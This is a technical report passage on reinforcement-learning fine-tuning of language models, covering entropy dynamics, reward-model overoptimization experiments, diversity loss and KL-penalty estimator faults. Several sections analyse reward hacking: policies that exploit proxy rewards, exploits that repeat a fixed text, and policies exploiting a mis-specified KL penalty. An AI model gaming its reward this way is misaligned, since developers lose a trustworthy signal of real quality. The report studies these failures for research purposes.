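Cui and colleagues tested the ordinary-gradient version by training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on fresh samples only, so clipping had no effect. They treated each whole answer as one action, calculated the covariance within each prompt's group of answers, and averaged the results over the batch.

The covariance and the entropy lost per step were both large early in training and then declined together. The covariance stayed positive throughout, which fits the steady fall in entropy. It was also higher on easy prompts than on hard ones, as expected if the model's most probable answers are more often right on easy prompts. Jin and colleagues likewise found that, even before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave correct answers higher average probabilities per token than incorrect ones.

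Cui and colleagues write in their abstract that the two quantities "matched exactly", which is too strong. The evidence is a plot of two similar curves, and any two curves that start high and level off will look alike. They also divided each answer's log-probability by its length, a step that isn't in the theorem.

Later checks at a finer scale found a much weaker relation. Jin and colleagues recorded both versions of the covariance while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B in five settings and found generally small rank correlations with entropy loss. Hao and colleagues compared the covariance estimate with the measured entropy change in three models and found correlations of at most 0.05.

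Hao and colleagues blame the way Cui and colleagues apply the formula to a batch. The identity compares tokens that compete at the same position, whereas the batch calculation compares each sampled token with the average over all positions. A probability of 0.30 is below the threshold $e^{-H}$ at a position with an entropy of 1 nat, but above it at a position with 2 nats. Pooling the two positions hides that difference. Their own estimate for a position $s$ uses the entropy at that position:

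$$\Delta H(s)\approx-\frac{\alpha}{L}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[\frac{c(a)\,A(a)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a)}\,\pi(a)\big(1-\pi(a)\big)\big(\log\pi(a)+H(s)\big)\right].$$

Here $L$ is the number of tokens in the group of answers, and $c(a)$ is 0 if clipping has removed the token's update and 1 otherwise. This estimate had a correlation of about 0.4 with the measured change, and a rank correlation of 0.61 to 0.72. It tracked the change far better than the pooled covariance did, but a correlation of 0.4 accounts for less than a fifth of the variance.

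Jin and colleagues instead suspect the optimiser, because the theory assumes a plain gradient step while developers usually train with AdamW, which rescales each weight's update using averages of past gradients. This mismatch may contribute, but Hao and colleagues' estimate also assumes a plain gradient step and does much better, so pooling probably explains at least part of the failure.

A third likely reason is that large positive and negative terms nearly cancel, so modest errors in individual terms can exceed the total. In the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, Cui and colleagues measured an average covariance of 0.003 per token. The top half of tokens averaged 0.152, so the bottom half must have averaged about −0.146. The top 0.02% averaged 5.65, which is why the remedies Clip-Cov and KL-Cov restrict updates on only a few tokens.

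### What the identity leaves out

The first half of the derivation is safer than the second. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* proves a continuous-time version of the first half, in which the rate of change of entropy equals minus the covariance between log-probability and the rate of change of log-probability. This version holds however the model produces its probabilities. The second half relies on the weaker assumption that each token's probability moves according to its own advantage.

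In a real model all tokens share the same weights. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, give the first-order formula for that case:

$$\Delta H\approx-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{a,a'\sim\pi}\big[A(a)\,\ell(a')\,u(a)^{\top}u(a')\big].$$

Here $\ell(a')$ is the token's log-probability minus the average, and $u(a)$ is the gradient of the log-probability of $a$ with respect to the weights. The product $u(a)^{\top}u(a')$ measures how much an update that raises one token's probability also raises another's. For simplicity, Petrenko and colleagues assume that this product is zero for any two different tokens. The assumption can't hold exactly, because the probability-weighted sum of the vectors $u(a)$ is zero, and perpendicular vectors sum to zero only if each one is zero. The tabular version doesn't need this assumption.

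Because answers share weights, an update can even make an answer with a positive advantage less likely. Suppose a good answer has an advantage of +1 and a gradient of length 1, while a bad answer has an advantage of −1 and a gradient of length 2. If the cosine between the gradients is 0.9, the good answer's log-probability changes in proportion to $1-0.9\times 2=-0.8$. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* proves more generally that when sampled answers have similar gradients and those with negative advantages dominate, all of the sampled answers become less likely. Their lost probability goes to text the policy did not sample, and if the sampled answers were the likely ones, entropy rises.

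The identity also holds the position fixed, but training changes which partial answers the policy writes. Average entropy can therefore change simply because the policy reaches more or fewer positions where the next token is uncertain.

Wang and colleagues argue that higher-order terms are negligible because the learning rate is around $10^{-6}$, but a small learning rate doesn't guarantee small changes in logits. The learning rate applies to weights, and each logit depends on billions of them. If logits moved by only about $10^{-6}$ per update, a token's probability ratio would need well over 100,000 updates to reach a clipping limit of 1.2. Hao and colleagues recorded clipping in the first ten steps of GRPO, so some logits move by far more than $10^{-6}$ per update.

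Higher-order terms matter most when the covariance is zero. If two equally good tokens each have a probability of 50%, a random update that changes the difference between their logits by 1, in either direction, lowers entropy from 0.69 to 0.58 nats. Sampling noise could have contributed in this way to the collapse in GX-Chen and colleagues' number-picking runs, where both numbers earned the same reward.

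Clipping can push entropy in either direction, depending on which updates it removes. Petrenko and colleagues present a theorem that it also limits the change:

$$(1-\epsilon_{\text{low}})H_{\text{old}}\le H_{\text{new}}\le(1+\epsilon_{\text{high}})H_{\text{old}},$$

where the two values of $\epsilon$ are the lower and upper clipping ranges. The bound is correct if every token's probability stays within the clipping range, which clipping doesn't guarantee. Even if the bound held, a 20% fall in each of ten rounds would leave only 11% of the original entropy.

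### What follows for reward hacking

The two-token example also applies when the high-scoring token begins an exploit. Reinforcing an exploit that the policy already uses in most answers should lower entropy, just as reinforcing a common correct answer does. Reinforcing a rare exploit should first raise the entropy of the choice between exploiting and answering normally. If the exploit's share of answers grows from 1% to 99%, the entropy of that choice rises from 0.06 nats to 0.69 at an even split and then returns to 0.06, so measurements taken only before and after would show no change.

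For whole answers, the prediction also depends on how varied the exploit is. If the policy exploits with probability $p$, the total entropy is

$$H=h(p)+p\,H_{\text{exploit}}+(1-p)\,H_{\text{normal}},$$

where $h(p)$ is the entropy of the choice and the other terms are the entropies of exploiting and normal answers. At $p=1\%$, adopting the exploit raises total entropy only if exploiting answers are less than 4.6 nats below normal ones. A normal answer of 1,000 tokens at 0.3 nats each has 300 nats. An exploit that repeats one fixed text would therefore lower total entropy from the start, even though the policy rarely used it. In the covariance identity, that fixed text counts as a likely answer, because each individual normal answer is far less probable.

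An engineer would probably miss the temporary rise. If the choice happens at a single token, its extra 0.63 nats adds only about 0.0006 nats to the average over 1,000 tokens.

These predictions are derived from the identity. Cui et al., Jin et al. and Hao et al. all trained on tasks with checkable answers, so their measurements don't test these predictions. A direct test would need a reward with a known loophole and a record of entropy at the positions where the exploit begins.

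## Experiments that train on a learned reward and score with a better one

Testing whether reward hacking and instability occur together requires a gold reward that can be consulted throughout training, and human judgement is too expensive for that. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the human judges with a large reward model, and later researchers have kept the basic design.

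### A reward model in place of human judges

The gold reward came from a 6-billion-parameter reward model built for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following version of GPT-3. Gao and colleagues used its scores to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They held back 10% of these comparisons for testing and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a GPT-3 policy, usually one with 1.2 billion parameters, against a single proxy and recorded both the proxy and gold scores. The starting policy's average score is set to zero, and one unit of gold reward is one standard deviation.

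The experiments used two optimisation methods, reinforcement learning and best-of-$n$ sampling. The reinforcement learning runs used PPO, with an explicit KL penalty in only one set of experiments. Best-of-$n$ sampling leaves the policy's weights unchanged. It draws $n$ answers from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The KL divergence of the kept answers from the policy's ordinary answers is $\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$, which is about 6 nats for $n=1{,}000$ and 10 nats for $n=60{,}000$.

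With both methods the gold reward rose, peaked and then fell, while the proxy reward went on climbing. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold reward with

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d).$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted separately for each method, and this $\beta$ is not the KL penalty coefficient. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ sets how fast the proxy's errors reduce it.

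Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying several and keeping the ones that fitted. They chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$. The reinforcement learning formula is less secure because its slope is infinite at $d=0$, so it can't be right near the start of training.

### One curve worked to its peak

Setting the slope of the reinforcement learning curve to zero gives $\alpha-\beta\ln d-\beta=0$, so the peak is at

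$$d^*=e^{\alpha/\beta-1},\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d^*)=\beta d^*.$$

Take $\alpha=0.8$ and $\beta=0.3$, which are round numbers for illustration rather than measured values.

| KL (nats) | $d$ | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.18 |
| 28 (peak) | 5.3 | 1.59 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.09 |
| 207 | 14.4 | 0 |

The policy falls back to its starting quality when $d$ reaches $e\,d^*$, about 2.7 times its value at the peak, for any $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Without a penalty, KL grew roughly as the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the steps. If quality peaks at step 1,000, then under the formula it would decline gradually and return to its starting level near step 2,700.

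Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$ and about the same $\alpha$. In the example, lowering $\beta$ from 0.3 to 0.25 moves the peak from 28 to 81 nats. The KL at which reward hacking begins therefore depends heavily on the reward model, so an engineer can't use one value for all of them.

### Hacking without instability

Gao and colleagues report no crash and no KL blow-up in any of these runs. KL rose almost without interruption. Because KL grows roughly as the square of a small change to the policy, steady movement in one direction would produce a quadratic rise, which looks like acceleration on a plot. Random wandering would produce a rise closer to a straight line.

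These runs therefore show reward hacking without runaway drift or a sudden collapse in reward. Gao and colleagues didn't report policy entropy, so we can't tell whether it collapsed.

Best-of-$n$ sampling is even better evidence, because it involves no training that could become unstable, yet the gold reward still peaks and falls as $n$ grows. Its KL divergence depends almost entirely on $n$, so a perfect reward model and a badly flawed one produce nearly the same drift at $n=1{,}000$. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) uses this property to put all its reward models under equal optimisation pressure. It also means that the KL divergence can't show whether the selected answers exploit the reward.

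KL is also a poor way to compare methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-$n$ to reach the same gold reward, and that it also took more KL for that reward to decline. They point out that a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which raises KL without affecting the proxy or gold reward. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike.

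The fall in gold reward needs a particular kind of error. Suppose the proxy equals the true value plus independent, normally distributed noise. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for noise, and each extra point of proxy reward brings an expected

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{true value})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{true value})+\operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

points of true value. With equal variances that is half a point. The gap between proxy and gold keeps widening, but the gold reward never goes down. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the actual fall to the policy's moving away from the kind of text on which the reward model was trained, where the proxy's scores stop tracking quality. (Heavy-tailed error could also break the link, and could do so at very small KL.)

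This supports one of the causal explanations from the start of the report, that drift leads to hacking. But the drift here was the ordinary kind that any successful training produces, so hacking could happen without the policy first becoming unstable.

### What a KL penalty buys

Gao and colleagues varied the strength of a KL penalty, which should reduce hacking if drift leads to it, using a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. The gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, whichever penalty they used. A stronger penalty made the run settle at a smaller KL, which had the same effect on gold reward as stopping early. At a given KL, the penalty raised the proxy reward without measurably improving the gold reward, so the gap between them was wider.

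They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. PPO also discourages large moves away from the policy that generated the latest batch, which restrains KL even in their runs without an explicit KL penalty.

Two later papers seem at first to contradict these results. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, trained four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and used GPT-4 as the judge. Plain PPO got much worse late in training. A KL penalty prevented most of that decline but also limited how much the policy improved. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) likewise reports that the penalty significantly reduces reward hacking but restricts what the policy can learn.

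Early stopping would explain both observations, because a run that settles before the steep part of the decline will finish with a higher score than one that goes well past its peak. A penalised run would contradict Gao and colleagues only if it beat the best checkpoint of an unpenalised one, and limited gains are not evidence of that.

Training past the peak can do a lot of damage. On prompts that ask for help, Miao and colleagues' method beat plain PPO in 76% of comparisons and lost 7%. It beat the model from before reinforcement learning by a similar margin, winning 72% and losing 9%, so plain PPO apparently left the model no better than it was before.

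### The same curve in direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of answers that people have already compared, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the reference model. With no separate reward model to exploit, DPO might be expected to avoid over-optimisation.

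Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. GPT-4 judged the summaries. With all three methods, quality rose and then fell as KL increased. When the KL penalty was weak, most runs peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data, then declined while KL kept rising. IPO kept KL lower than the other two methods did, and its quality declined less.

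Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic in KL. However, a quadratic in $d$, the form of their best-of-$n$ formula, fitted about as well, so these results are little evidence for the logarithm in the reinforcement learning formula.

DPO on a fixed dataset can over-optimise even though it never samples from the policy during training, so over-optimisation doesn't require the sampling feedback loop that Sinha and colleagues describe. Rafailov and colleagues caution that reward hacking isn't well defined without a separate proxy reward, and that the decline may have a different cause than in ordinary RLHF.

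Newer experiments again train with a proxy judge. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) used an online form of DPO for creative writing. The current policy wrote two stories, and a language model acting as the proxy judge picked the better one. The gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of new story pairs.

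One 4-billion-parameter proxy judge wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Training raised its agreement with the gold judge from 60.0% to 83.2% on a fixed set of stories. The policy that learned from this trained judge reached a gold rating of 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. At that step, a policy that learned from the untrained version was rated 542. If these ratings follow the usual Elo scale, the first policy's best checkpoint would beat its last one about 85% of the time.

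Judges that gave a verdict without reasoning were less accurate on the fixed stories, yet they trained policies with higher peaks in seven of eight matched comparisons. Raychev and colleagues trained the two kinds of judge by different methods, so reasoning itself may not have caused the difference, and a follow-up with another gold judge was inconclusive. Still, a judge's accuracy on a fixed test set was clearly a poor predictor of how much a policy could exploit it, because exploitation depends on the judge's accuracy on the text that the policy goes on to write.

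### How much drift the preference data can support

Gao and colleagues found that more preference data helped, but they couldn't find a clean rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. Suppose gold rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the proxy learns from $M$ comparisons, and the policy may drift by at most $K$ nats. They prove that the average gain in gold reward is at most

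$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the chance that a given response is relevant to the prompt.

The drift limit comes from a standard inequality, by which the gain is at most $K/t+t\sigma^2/2$ for every positive $t$. This bound is smallest at $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The data limit arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and nothing in the data identifies a good response outside that set. The best of $N$ draws from a normal distribution lies only about $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ standard deviations above the mean, so more data brings diminishing returns.

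The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm, which justifies about twice the KL budget but raises the possible gain by only about 41%.

They tested the data limit with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ accounted for 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward and $\ln M$ for 99.0%, no real difference. For the two larger proxies with noiseless preferences, the tests favoured $\sqrt{\ln M}$.

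This work improves the advice about when to stop, but Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model and trained no policy, so their results have no bearing on stability. Their proof also explains why the gold reward levels off but not why it falls. In the construction that achieves the predicted gain, the proxy is the best possible estimate of the gold reward given the data. Optimising such an estimate never lowers the expected gold reward, so a fall requires a worse proxy.

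### Loss of variety in RLHF

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) measured how varied the policy's answers were, which the experiments above did not. It studied 7-billion-parameter models that summarised posts or followed instructions. The researchers sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts and compared them by how many distinct word sequences they contained, how similar their meanings were, and how often they contradicted one another.

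Answers to the same prompt varied substantially less after RLHF than after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model only imitates good answers. Across different prompts, diversity fell less, and only on some measures. Both drops occurred even with a KL penalty, whose coefficient of 0.05 Kirk and colleagues chose because it balanced performance and over-optimisation well.

How much variety is lost depends on the setting and on what counts as variety. In GX-Chen and colleagues' open-ended writing experiment, described earlier, the number of distinct answers barely fell after GRPO. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* separates the spread of next-token predictions from the variety of finished answers, and finds that supervised fine-tuning and reward-based training affect the two differently. A fall in policy entropy therefore can't be used to measure the losses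 that Kirk and colleagues found.

### Does the loss follow the hacking or the optimisation?

In Kirk and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4 preferred the RLHF models' answers to those of the supervised models, even on new kinds of input. This was their best measure of quality, and it improved even as the answers became less varied. Some reward hacking may still have occurred, since they didn't track a gold reward through training. But a policy's answers can evidently become alike before their quality peaks.

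A small calculation shows why one would expect this. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes three answers with reference probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 and true qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is 60% true quality and 40% a spurious score that favours the rare third answer. If the spurious scores are 0, 0 and 1, for example, the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the worst answer earns the most. Removing the spurious part gives 0.54, 0.36 and 0.24, which ranks the answers correctly. The table gives the best policy under each reward as the KL penalty weakens.

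| Penalty coefficient | Quality, flawed reward | Entropy, flawed reward (nats) | Quality, correct reward | Entropy, correct reward (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.42 |
| 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.12 |
| 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.90 | below 0.001 |

Under the flawed reward, quality rises and then falls, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Entropy falls to near zero under both rewards, but sooner under the correct one. It stays higher for a while under the flawed reward because the policy divides its probability between the best answer and the exploit. Hacking would reduce variety more than real improvement would if many answers were equally good and the exploit were a single fixed text.

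Experiments can also hold the proxy reward roughly constant and change how varied the answers are. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds a bonus for novelty. Two of its models gave more varied answers than they did after ordinary RLHF, with about the same reward-model scores. This is possible because the ordinary objective doesn't reward variety. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) points out that the best policy under a KL penalty is the one closest to the reference model among all policies with the same average reward, and a more varied policy may achieve that reward too.

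The curiosity experiment is also the best hint of a link between more varied outputs and less reward hacking. GPT-4 rated the more varied policies higher even where their proxy scores were no better, which could mean they exploited the reward model less. But GPT-4 was rating answers to questions unlike the training data, so the varied policies may instead have generalised better.

Miao and colleagues suggest that reward hacking and entropy are linked through *energy loss*, the drop in the total size of the model's internal activations between the input and output of its last layer. Energy loss grew during training and was largest in answers that GPT-4 flagged as hacking. They also prove that, below a certain threshold, greater energy loss lowers an upper bound on the entropy of the output. But entropy can be anywhere below that bound, so the proof doesn't show that the hacking answers had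 low entropy, or that limiting energy loss would prevent entropy from falling.

A cleaner experiment would train the same policy for the same number of steps against good and bad proxies, and measure variety as well as gold reward. Gao and colleagues ran nearly this experiment, with proxies that differed a thousandfold in size, but didn't measure variety. If answers became equally alike under the best and worst proxies, optimisation alone would explain the loss of variety. The evidence so far tends to support that explanation, mainly because variety fell in models whose answers were getting better.

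## Runaway KL divergence in RLHF training with PPO

In Gao and colleagues' runs, KL divergence rose smoothly even as the policy hacked its reward. Reward hacking alone therefore doesn't explain a KL blow-up, because the KL penalty is supposed to pull a drifting policy back toward the reference model. In PPO, the penalty's effect depends on the critic, the penalty coefficient and the KL estimate, and a fault in any of them can weaken or even reverse it.

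### How a large update can feed the next one

PPO subtracts a penalty at each token, and these penalties add up to $\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ for the whole answer, which is how *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) writes the penalty. The last token is the only one that also receives the reward model's score, as described in *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (Sun, Gupta and Iyyer, 2023).

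The critic therefore has to predict all the remaining penalties as well as the score. Suppose answers have 100 tokens, $\beta$ is 0.05, and the policy has drifted by 0.1 nats per token, so the critic has learned to predict a total penalty of 0.5. One oversized update then raises the drift to 0.5 nats per token and the penalty to 2.5. Until the critic adjusts, the first token of every answer looks 2.0 worse than predicted, whether or not it was a good choice. Ziegler and colleagues scaled their reward model's scores to a standard deviation of 1, and on that scale the error is larger than most differences in quality.

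Many PPO implementations subtract the batch average from the advantages, but this doesn't solve the problem. The error shrinks from 2.0 at the first token to almost nothing at the last, although the usual advantage estimator reduces it by giving less weight to distant rewards. After the subtraction, early tokens therefore look bad and late ones look good. Updates based on these advantages can move the policy further from the reference model, which makes the next penalties larger.

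This loop is plausible, but most of the evidence for it is indirect. *OpenRLHF* (2024), which describes an open-source training library, lists several measures that would help a lagging critic: initializing it from the reward model's weights, giving it a higher learning rate than the policy, and freezing the policy while the critic starts learning.

### The adaptive coefficient

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds could end at quite different KL values. For some experiments they therefore adjusted $\beta$ during training to reach a chosen target:

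$$e_t=\operatorname{clip}\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t-\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},-0.2,\,0.2\right),\qquad \beta_{t+1}=\beta_t(1+0.1\,e_t).$$

The coefficient can change by at most 2% per update, which prevents sudden jumps but makes the controller slow. With a target of 10 nats and a starting $\beta$ of 0.1, KL starts at zero, so $\beta$ falls by 2% per update until KL reaches 8 nats. If that takes 100 updates, $\beta$ has dropped to 0.013, so KL is penalized only weakly as it approaches the target.

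Suppose KL jumps to 50 nats. The controller raises $\beta$ at the same rate as it would at 12 nats, so $\beta$ needs about 102 updates to return to 0.1. If KL takes another 100 updates to fall to 10, $\beta$ will have reached 0.72. Even a policy with KL on target would then incur a penalty of 7.2, far more than the reward it could usually gain from better answers.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) reports that PPO's reward began to drop partway through training under adaptive KL control with an initial coefficient of 0.05. The paper attributes the drop to a KL term so large that it dominated the reward. Without KL control, PPO reached a high reward with no such drop, but at a much higher KL. This suggests that the penalty caused the drop, rather than the reward model. The comparison doesn't include a fixed coefficient, so it can't show that adapting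 the coefficient was the cause.

### How large a spike one rare token can produce

A single unlikely token can make a sampled KL estimate spike, as the three-token example at the start of the report showed. The estimate in that example is known as $k_3$, and the other common one is $k_1$. With $r=\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)/\pi(a)$ for a sampled token $a$,

$$k_1=-\log r,\qquad k_3=r-1-\log r.$$

Both $k_1$ and $k_3$ average to the true KL divergence when the tokens come from the policy itself, because $r$ then averages 1. A single $k_1$ value can be negative, while $k_3$ never is. For example, at a position with two possible tokens, the reference model might give each a probability of 0.5 while the policy gives them 0.99 and 0.01.

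| Sampled token | Share of draws | $k_1$ (nats) | $k_3$ (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 99% | +0.68 | +0.19 |
| Rare | 1% | −3.9 | +45.1 |
| Average | | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In a batch of 1,000 tokens, one draw of the rare token adds 0.045 nats to the average $k_3$, enough to nearly double a reading of 0.05. In a batch of 500,000 tokens, the same draw would have a negligible effect, but one draw of a token with a policy probability of one in a million would add 1 nat to the average.

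Logging both estimates helps to identify such spikes, because a rare token like this one pushes $k_3$ up and $k_1$ down, whereas a broad shift in the policy should raise both. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) removes this source of noise by averaging over the whole vocabulary at each position, which in the example would give 0.64 every time. Sun and colleagues note that this takes a lot of memory.

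The problem is worse when $r$ is a single ratio for a whole answer. If the reference model's log-probability is higher by 0.1 at each of 100 tokens, $r$ is about 22,000. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) compared KL estimators on diffusion language models, which generate text by gradually filling in or refining it. Training was smooth with $k_2=\tfrac12(\log r)^2$, which does not grow exponentially in $\log r$.

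### Negative KL estimates

Individual negative values of $k_1$ are not a fault when it is part of the reward, although *MDPO* (2025), also on diffusion language models, warns that subtracting $k_1$ may reward a model for "negative divergences". In the example, the policy uses the rare token much less than the reference model does, so a bonus for choosing it pulls the policy back towards the reference. Clamping negative values to zero, as the AlpacaFarm library does, removes that bonus and biases the estimate upwards.

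A negative average is a different matter. True KL can't be negative, so a persistently negative average means that the tokens didn't come from the distribution that the software used to score them. If the sampler draws from $\mu$ while the software scores with $\pi$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}[k_1]=\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi).$$

The average is negative whenever the sampler's distribution is closer to the reference model than to the policy.

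Suppose the software enforces a minimum length by forbidding the end-of-text token, but ignores that ban when it calculates probabilities. At some position the policy gives "end" a probability of 0.99 and the only other token 0.01, while the reference model gives each 0.5. The sampler always picks the other token, so $k_1$ is always −3.9, even though the policy's true KL is 0.64. The $k_3$ estimate would be too high, at 45.1. Sampling only from the most probable tokens can have a similar effect, because the policy can move probability to tokens that the sampler never draws.

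With $k_1$ in the reward, each visit to this position adds $3.9\beta$ to the reward, so training can reinforce earlier choices that lead there. If the software instead differentiates $k_1$ as part of the loss, each update lowers the permitted token's probability under the policy's own scores, and nothing in the $k_1$ term stops the decrease.

A policy that learns to seek out these positions is reward hacking, because PPO trains on the score minus the penalty and the policy raises that total without staying close to the reference model. The policy is exploiting the penalty rather than the reward model, so a perfect reward model wouldn't help, but applying the same ban in sampling and scoring would. When $k_1$ is part of the loss, the problem is better described as a bug, since the policy doesn't have to discover anything by trial and error. A negative KL estimate alone doesn't show that the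 policy has learned to exploit the penalty.

### An accurate estimate with the wrong gradient

An estimate of the KL divergence can be correct on average and still push the policy in the wrong direction. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) tests $k_1$ and $k_3$ in both the reward and the loss. In the reward, the estimate acts as a fixed score for the tokens the policy chose, whereas in the loss, the software differentiates the estimate.

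The table applies their gradient formulas to the two-token example. A positive number means the penalty raises the rare token's logit on average, which moves the policy back towards the reference model.

| Estimate and placement | Average push on the rare token's logit | Training in Shah and colleagues' experiments |
|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ in the reward | $+0.045\beta$ | Stable |
| $k_1$ in the loss | 0 | Unstable in some runs |
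| $k_3$ in the reward | $-0.44\beta$ | Partial or complete collapse |
| $k_3$ in the loss | $+0.49\beta$ | Stable |

With $k_3$ in the reward, the rare token incurs a penalty of $45.1\beta$, so the policy learns to use it even less, which makes the next penalty larger. The penalty is meant to keep the policy close to the reference model, but here it pushes the policy away about ten times as hard as $k_1$ would pull it back. With $k_1$ in the loss, the penalty's gradient averages zero but still adds noise to individual updates, which Shah and colleagues suggest as the cause of the instability.

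The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on mathematics problems with checkable answers, with four values of the penalty coefficient $\beta$ from 0.05 to 1. When the $k_3$ penalty was added to the reward, training collapsed at every value, and accuracy fell on held-out problems. Runs that placed the penalty elsewhere used the same answer checker, so loopholes in the checker can't alone explain the difference. The algorithm also had no critic, so a penalty can destabilise training even without a lagging value estimate.

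Sun and colleagues got a different result in RLHF. They too put $k_3$ in the reward, and their PPO policy won 49.0% of comparisons with an older OpenAI model, against 46.7% with $k_1$. But they used a $\beta$ of only 0.02, trained for 100 steps, and adjusted about 0.2% of the model's weights using low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Without any penalty, the policy won 48.2%, so in this setting it apparently didn't drift far enough for the penalty's faults to matter. They suspect that LoRA kept the policy from drifting, but lacked the resources to test this by training all the weights.

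Even $k_1$ in the reward can fail under GRPO. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) subtracted it from the reward before GRPO's group normalisation, and training collapsed at all three model sizes they tried, from 1.7 to 30 billion parameters. They attribute the collapse to normalising the task reward and the KL penalty together. For instance, when all the answers in a group are correct, only the KL penalties differ. Dividing by their standard deviation cancels $\beta$, so even a tiny penalty produces full-sized advantages. Shah and colleagues' stable runs compared each answer with the average of the others and didn't divide by the standard deviation.

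Yao and colleagues also criticise the usual GRPO penalty in the loss because it penalises each token only for its own divergence. An early token can lead the policy into text that the reference model would rarely write, so its penalty should also reflect the later divergence. Their method adds up the remaining log-ratios and subtracts $\beta$ times their sum from the token's normalised advantage. For the largest model, this raised the chance of solving a problem from the MATH500 benchmark within 16 attempts from 90% to 96%. The 4-billion-parameter model did clearly better with the ordinary penalty on two of six benchmarks.

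*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on a large open model, makes a smaller correction by multiplying $k_3$ by the importance ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{old}}$. *Scaling the Scaling Logic* (2026) uses the same formula for training on logic puzzles. On fresh samples the ratio is 1, so the estimate stays the same, but its gradient changes from $(1-r)\nabla\log\pi$ to $-\log r\,\nabla\log\pi$. When the policy draws the rare token in the example, the size of the multiplier on its gradient shrinks from 49 to 3.9. DeepSeek credits the correction with helping training converge stably.

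### Forward KL and the critic

In *Beyond Reverse KL*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found instability when they changed the divergence used in the penalty. They trained GPT-2-large with PPO to write positive film reviews. They used a sentiment classifier's score as both the reward and the true goal, so there was no gap between proxy and gold reward. When they put the penalty in the reward, forward KL grew fastest, reverse KL grew slowest, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a compromise between the two, fell in between.

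Under their formulas, the rare token above receives a bonus of $3.9\beta$ with reverse KL, a penalty of about $30\beta$ with Jensen–Shannon, and a penalty of about $196\beta$ with forward KL. Wang, Jiang and colleagues argue that such large swings make it hard for the critic to learn. Moving the forward and Jensen–Shannon penalties into the loss gave a better trade-off between reward and divergence.

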